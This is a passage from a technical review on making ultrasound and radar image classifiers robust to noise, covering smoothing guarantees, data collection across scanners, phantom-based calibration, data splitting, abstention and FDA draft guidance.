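Training with random noise protects a network only weakly against attacks, because an attacker needs a much smaller change than random noise does. Adding noise when the classifier is in use gives a guarantee, though a limited one. Suppose a program makes many copies of an image, adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and returns the most common answer. If a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies gets that answer, and $p$ is more than half, no change to the image shorter than

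$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. For $\sigma = 0.1$ and $p = 0.99$, the limit is 0.23, or less than half a grey level per pixel in a 128 by 128 image. A larger $\sigma$ extends the guarantee only if the classifier can still recognise the image through the extra noise. Speckle-like noise would give almost no guarantee against fine stripes.

Despeckling has a similar weakness. The denoising that Dietrich and McShannon tested on thyroid scans helped only partly, even though the attacker had not prepared for it. An attacker who knows about a despeckling network can include it in the search for a disturbance that survives despeckling or that the network turns into a false detail.

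Training with added speckle probably offers little help against objects placed in the scene. A corner reflector adds a strong, stable echo, which radar despeckling methods are supposed to preserve. Peng and colleagues tried training on simulated reflectors, which is a more direct defence.

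## Collecting data and testing so that noise failures show

Simulated noise prepares a classifier only for conditions that its developers thought to simulate. Real images can cover other conditions, but only if developers plan the collection to include them, because even a large dataset may come from one scanner, one gain setting or one field. A test set from the same source will have the same gaps, and the classifier will score well on it.

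### Which collection choice addresses which failure

| Collection choice | Failure it helps to find or prevent |
|---|---|
| Several scanners or radar sensors | Reliance on one maker's filtering, grain size or noise pattern |
| Gain, depth and compression varied on purpose | Thresholds and features that fit only one setting |
| Repeated scans of the same patient or scene | Answers that change with the sensor noise or the speckle |
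| Raw or complex data kept | Unrealistic noise tests, and settings that nobody tried during the examination |
| Settings recorded with each image | Errors that nobody can trace to a cause |
| Every class collected on every device and background | Background shortcuts |

Varying a setting is most informative when the patient stays the same. If one hospital displays images with a dynamic range of 40 decibels and another uses 60, a difference in accuracy may come from the patients rather than the setting. An operator can rule this out by storing images of the same lesion at both settings.

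Extra images of the same patient add less information about overall accuracy than their number suggests. If a patient's images tend to be right or wrong together, with a correlation of $\rho$, then $k$ images of that patient are worth about

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, six images are worth 1.2, so 1,200 images of 200 patients measure accuracy about as precisely as single images of 240 patients. BUS-UCLM, one of the breast collections that Wang compared, has 683 images but only 38 patient identifiers. Repeated images are good for measuring the effect of a setting, but they cannot replace more patients.

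With raw ultrasound data, a developer can rebuild the images from an examination at any compression setting, as Byra and colleagues did for breast tumours, and can add noise at the stage where it arises. With complex-valued radar data, a developer can similarly produce several versions of one scene with different numbers of looks.

When scanner settings are not recorded, developers have to guess at a correction. Radhachandran and colleagues stretched each ultrasound image's brightness so that its 2nd and 98th percentiles filled the available range, to offset differences in gain. After logarithmic compression, changing the gain adds a constant to every grey level and changing the display range multiplies the differences between grey levels, so a stretch can undo both. But it cannot recover echoes that have turned fully black or white. The result also depends on what the image shows, because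 a large shadow shifts the percentiles and so changes the brightness of the tissue beside it.

### When one scanner supplies most of the cancers

In an invented dataset of 400 breast images, half of them malignant, scanner A belongs to a cancer clinic and scanner B to a general hospital. A program recognises only the scanner and labels every image from A malignant and every image from B benign:

| | Scanner A | Scanner B | Both |
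|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant images | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Benign images | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 87.5% | 80% |
| Malignant recall | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Benign recall | 0% | 100% | 70% |

The program is 80% accurate without using the lesion. A random split would not expose this problem, because the test images would have the same mixture of scanners as the training images. Its accuracy on each scanner also looks respectable. The failure appears only in recall calculated separately for each class on each scanner.

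One remedy is to discard images until each scanner has equal numbers of both classes, which leaves 160 of the 400. Another is to weight the images so that class no longer depends on scanner. Each malignant image from scanner B then counts four times, and the weighted set is equivalent to about 233 equally weighted images. But a network can memorise 20 heavily weighted cancers, so it is better to collect more malignant images from scanner B. Radhachandran and colleagues capped each source dataset at 50,000 frames per training pass. This prevents the largest dataset from dominating but doesn't remove any association between source and class.

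### Shaya's experiment on viewing angle

More varied datasets are usually also larger, which makes it hard to tell whether variety or size helped. Shaya separated the two in an experiment on ATRNet-STAR by giving every network 230 training images per vehicle type and varying only the depression angle, which is how steeply the radar points down. The dataset has images at 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Shaya trained networks on every selection of one, two or three of these angles, dividing the images equally among the chosen angles, and tested each network at the angles it had not seen.

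Mean accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Guessing would give 2.5%. For a given gap, training on more angles did not help:

| Gap to the nearest training angle | One training angle | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 57.9% | 57.5% | 56.3% |
| 30° | 39.3% | 36.8% | – |
| 45° | 26.0% | – | – |

Accuracy varied widely around these averages. At a gap of 15 degrees, it ranged from 37% to 73%, and the 60-degree images were always the hardest to classify. For test images at 45 degrees, training only on 30-degree images gave 71.0% accuracy. Replacing half of the training images with 60-degree ones left accuracy at 71.3%, but replacing half with 15-degree ones lowered it to 63.9%, since those images were less relevant to the test.

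Collecting at more angles still reduces the gap for a developer who does not know which angle will occur in use. If all four angles are equally likely, Shaya's figures imply an average accuracy of about 62% for the best single training angle, 70% for the best pair and 72% for the best three. These averages have to use validation scores for the angles in the training data, and those scores are probably too high because the dataset contains near-duplicate images.

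The experiment provides little direct information about noise, because changing the depression angle changes the length of the shadows and which parts of a vehicle reflect strongly, and so changes the evidence in the image. Speckle cannot explain why accuracy kept falling as the gap grew, because a step of 15 degrees already replaces nearly all of the speckle pattern. The result also does not show that training on several noise levels is useless. Noise hides evidence without altering the vehicle, so what a network learns at one noise level may carry over more easily to another. The same design would work well for studying noise, with the number of images held fixed and the network trained on selected noise levels and tested on the rest.

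A further result from Shaya bears more closely on noise. Some networks had training images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle, while the other ten types appeared only at a distant angle. One might expect the ten to benefit from the network's experience with the others. Instead, they did worse than when no type had images at the test angle:

| Training angle of the ten types | Test angle | No type seen at test angle | The other 30 types seen there |
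|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% |
| 15° | 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% |
| 15° | 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% |

In the last case, the networks assigned 89.5% of the images of the ten types to one of the other 30, and these mistakes made up about 98% of their errors. Shaya suggests that the networks had learned to treat the look of the angle as a sign of those 30 types. A network could learn to misuse noise in the same way. If all of a hospital's noisy training images show benign lumps, a network may learn to treat noise as a sign that a lump is benign, and adding more noisy benign images would strengthen the link. The training set therefore needs examples of every class at each noise level.

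### Calibrating one scanner to another with a phantom

Collecting every class on every scanner at every setting is expensive. Soylu and Oelze (2022), in *Calibrating Data Mismatches in Deep Learning-Based Quantitative Ultrasound Using Setting Transfer Functions*, proposed collecting the full training set at one setting and measuring the differences between settings with a phantom, a test object of known properties. Their method works on raw echoes after beamforming. At depth $x$ and frequency $f$, they treat the strength of the echo as a product,

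$$W(f, x) = S(f, x)\,P(f, x),$$

where $S$ describes the scanner at its current setting and $P$ the material. If the probe stays clamped in one place on the phantom while the setting changes, $P$ is the same both times and cancels out:

$$\Gamma(f, x) = \frac{W_{\text{test}}(f, x)}{W_{\text{train}}(f, x)} = \frac{S_{\text{test}}(f, x)}{S_{\text{train}}(f, x)}.$$

Multiplying the training echoes by $\Gamma$ makes them resemble echoes recorded at the test setting. At frequencies where the echo is weak, however, the ratio is mostly noise, and using it directly could amplify that noise. Soylu and Oelze therefore used the filter

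$$\frac{|\Gamma|}{1 + |\Gamma|^2/\text{SNR}},$$

where SNR is the strength of the echo relative to the receiver's noise at that frequency. If $|\Gamma|$ is 2, the filter multiplies the echo by 1.92 at an SNR of 100 but by only 0.4 at an SNR of 1.

The task was to tell two other phantoms apart, so guessing would be right half the time. The network learned from echoes at a 9-megahertz pulse setting, a focus of 2 centimetres and full output power. Each test changed one of these. Soylu and Oelze either converted the training echoes and retrained the network, or kept the network and converted the test echoes back. They also tried fine-tuning the network on 50 frames of the two phantoms at the new setting:

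| Change at the test | No calibration | Training echoes converted | Test echoes converted | Fine-tuned on 50 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse at 5 megahertz | 55.3% | 95.3% | 91.7% | 94.2% |
| Focus at 1 and 3 centimetres | 64.4% | 93.0% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| Power lowered by 6 decibels | 70.3% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 97.4% |

The network scored 99.6% when the setting did not change. Calibration required ten frames from a single position on the phantom and no new recordings of the objects to be classified, but Soylu and Oelze chose the training settings using validation frames from the test condition. They later summarised this work with different figures, presumably from a revised version, in which scores rose from 52%, 84% and 85% to 96%, 96% and 98%.

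The power test helps to separate two effects of a weak signal: the smaller scale of the echoes and the lower signal-to-noise ratio. Lowering the output by 6 decibels halves the amplitude of the echoes but leaves the receiver's noise unchanged, so the noise becomes four times as strong relative to the echo intensity. Calibration recovered almost all of the accuracy, even though it cannot restore the lost signal-to-noise ratio. The network had therefore failed because of the change in scale, and simply rescaling each recording might have worked as well.

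### From one machine to another

Soylu and Oelze (2023), in *Machine-to-Machine Transfer Function in Deep Learning-Based Quantitative Ultrasound*, applied the method to two scanners from different makers, using the same probe on both. A ResNet-50 that had learned to distinguish two phantoms on the first scanner was 50.0% accurate on the second, with an AUC of 0.41. After calibration, its accuracy was about 88% and its AUC was 0.99.

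Much of this gain came from normalisation, an ordinary step in which software subtracts the average from the data and divides by the standard deviation:

| Training echoes converted | Source of the average and standard deviation | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | First scanner | 50.0% | 0.41 |
| No | Second scanner | 75.1% | 0.95 |
| Yes | First scanner | 50.0% | 0.36 |
| Yes | Converted training echoes | 86.1% | 0.99 |
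| Yes | Second scanner | 88.4% | 0.99 |

Using the second scanner's own average and standard deviation raised accuracy to 75% without any phantom, so the rise from 75% to 88% is the fairer measure of what converting the echoes adds. Without any test recordings, the method still reached 86%. That result matters more in practice because a hospital that has just bought a scanner has no patient data from it.

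Much of the remaining error seems to come from the decision threshold. When Soylu and Oelze converted the test echoes instead, accuracy was only 81%, although the AUC was 0.995. If the scores for the two phantoms followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give an accuracy of about 97% at that AUC.

The choice of calibration phantom may also matter. Accuracy was 88.4% with one phantom and 84.0% with another, but the difference is only about twice its standard error. Recording 1,000 frames while moving the probe by hand gave about the same accuracy (88.5%) as recording ten frames with the probe clamped (88.4%).

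The method needs raw echoes, which most hospitals do not store. A frame of the size used in these experiments takes about 1 megabyte at two bytes per sample, so storage is a smaller obstacle than access to the data. The experiments also used the same probe on both machines, and uniform phantoms instead of patients, whose fat and muscle distort the beam differently from person to person. This calibration matches the average strength of each frequency, but it does not remove haze or shadows, or recover echoes weaker than the noise. Soylu, Chandrasekeran and colleagues have since built on the approach in *Migration of Deep Learning Models Across Ultrasound Scanners* (2025).

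### Splitting the data and measuring the noise

A test plan should first state which conditions the classifier must handle, because they determine how to split the data. Keeping all of a patient's images in either the training set or the test set measures performance on new patients at the same hospital. Holding out a whole hospital, or a whole scene for radar, measures performance somewhere new, and a developer needs this harder test to claim that the classifier works elsewhere.

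Splitting data by patient works only if all of a patient's images share one identifier. Wang's software stopped if any identifiers were missing and kept images with the same identifier together, even when their diagnoses differed. But each of the 1,875 images in the BUS-BRA collection has its own identifier, so splitting them by identifier is the same as splitting them at random. Wang also did not search for duplicate images, and the same woman could appear in two collections under different identifiers.

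The noise levels in the test should come from real equipment. For ultrasound, this takes four steps:

1. Record with the transmitter off at each combination of gain and depth that the clinic uses.
2. Compare these recordings with ordinary scans to find the signal-to-noise ratio at the depth of each lesion.
3. Choose test levels from that distribution, such as the median and the noisiest 10% and 1% of scans.
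4. Add the recorded noise to the raw echoes, or scan willing patients again at lower output power.

If the probe does not move, lowering the power leaves the speckle nearly unchanged, so any new error probably comes from the receiver's noise. For radar, the noise estimate supplied with products such as Sentinel-1's makes the second step easier.

Test results should include a separate score for each noise level. If a classifier is wrong on 40% of the noisiest twentieth of scans and 10% of the rest, its overall error rate is 11.5%, too close to 10% to reveal the problem with noisy scans. The overall rate is still useful for deciding how much the noisy scans matter, because it reflects how common they are.

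### Scores by class and device, controls and repeats

Measuring recall for each class on each device takes many cases. If the test set has ten cancers from one scanner and the classifier finds nine, the true malignant recall on that scanner could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%. Measuring a recall of 85% to within 5 percentage points takes about 196 malignant cases per scanner, or nearly 1,000 for five scanners, while the BUSI dataset has 210 in total.

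A classifier's probabilities also need checking. A well-calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.8. Across breast collections, Wang found an average gap of 0.180 between confidence and accuracy. Temperature scaling reduced the gap to 0.150 by dividing the network's raw scores by one fitted constant before turning them into probabilities. This method doesn't change the order of the scores, so it cannot correct a network that ranks benign lesions above malignant ones.

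A developer can check for background shortcuts by repeating Shaya's background-only and vehicle-only tests, which take two extra training runs per setting. Shaya recommends publishing the results beside every accuracy figure. To check for noise shortcuts, a developer could similarly train a network on recordings made with the transmitter off, each labeled with the diagnosis of the patient scanned in that session. These recordings contain no echoes, so accuracy above chance would mean that equipment noise is correlated with the diagnosis in the dataset.

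Repeated scans, some with the probe clamped in place and some after a small shift, show how much of a classifier's error persists from scan to scan. Suppose that a classifier is wrong on 10% of scans, and that its answers differ in 8% of pairs of scans of the same patient. One answer in each of those pairs is wrong, which accounts for 4 of the 10 percentage points. The other 6 points come from patients whom the classifier gets wrong both times, and averaging a few scans would not help most of them. High agreement between scans does not show that a classifier is accurate, since a program that calls every lump benign also gives the same answer each time.

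### Refusing to classify a poor image

Some scans are too noisy to classify reliably, and a program can refuse to give an answer for them. Refusal can make the published score look better even when fewer cancers are found. In an invented clinic, 1,000 patients include 100 with cancer. One scan in ten is poor, and the poor scans include 20 of the cancers because deep lesions return weak echoes. The classifier finds 90% of cancers on good scans and 50% on poor ones:

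| | Classifies every scan | Refuses poor scans, no follow-up | Refuses poor scans, good second scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 82 | 72 | 90 |
| Cancers missed or left without an answer | 18 | 28 | 10 |
| Recall on the scans it classified | 82% | 90% | 90% |
| Extra scans | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Both versions that refuse poor scans have a reported recall of 90%, but without follow-up the clinic finds ten fewer cancers than if the program had classified every scan. Testers should therefore count refused patients in the total and report what happens to them. A second scan won't always help, because rescanning doesn't change how deep a lesion is. If poor scans are more common in heavier patients, those patients will wait longer for an answer, so testers should also report refusal rates by patient group.

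Noise may raise a network's confidence, so confidence is a doubtful basis for refusing to classify an image. Shaya warns that if the training data lack a vehicle type at a given angle, the network will give a confident wrong answer instead of "unknown", although the published results give labels rather than confidence scores. Shaya proposes comparing the new image's angle with the nearest training angle for each candidate class, which does not depend on the network, and passing the image to an analyst if the gap is large. Under a similar rule for noise, the system would refuse a scan if its measured signal-to-noise ratio was lower than any at which the developers had tested both benign and malignant cases.

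Developers should set the limit before they see the test results, so they cannot choose it to exclude the images the classifier got wrong.

### What the FDA asks for

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including diagnostic software, before they go on sale in the United States. Its most relevant document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is a draft that recommends what makers should include in an application. The trade publication MedTech Dive reported that one concern behind the draft is that a model might learn to recognise features of images from a particular scanner or clinic.

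For software that takes images from another device, the FDA recommends that the labelling list the compatible devices or their specifications, along with acceptable acquisition protocols. Makers should name the sites that supplied the development and validation data, and give results with confidence intervals. They should generally break performance down by patient group, geographic site and "data collection equipment". *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, adds that validation data should come from different sites than the training data.

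The draft is less specific about image quality. It recommends that makers explain how users can ensure that input data are compatible with and appropriate for the device, and that they describe known limitations. The labelling recommendations set no maximum noise level and do not include reporting repeat-scan agreement or the rate of refused images. A maker could follow all of them without reporting how the classifier behaves on the noisiest scans from an approved scanner.

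The recommendations are not binding, and they were still in draft in October 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the final version as a lower priority, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. The FDA's related *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is already final. It covers changes that a maker describes in advance, which might include support for another scanner.

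The draft applies to commercial applications, not research papers, but it is a useful standard for judging published evaluations, and few of the ultrasound studies come close to meeting it. Arriz-Jorquiera and colleagues trained and tested on images from a single hospital. Wang tested across collections and reported results for each pairing, but could not separate them by scanner because the public datasets do not consistently record the equipment. Soylu and Oelze compared machines, but only on phantoms. Radhachandran and colleagues observe that most studies of ultrasound foundation models use different test data, often private, and have no standard way of splitting it, so outsiders cannot easily add the missing checks. Companies may have submitted fuller results to the FDA without publishing them.
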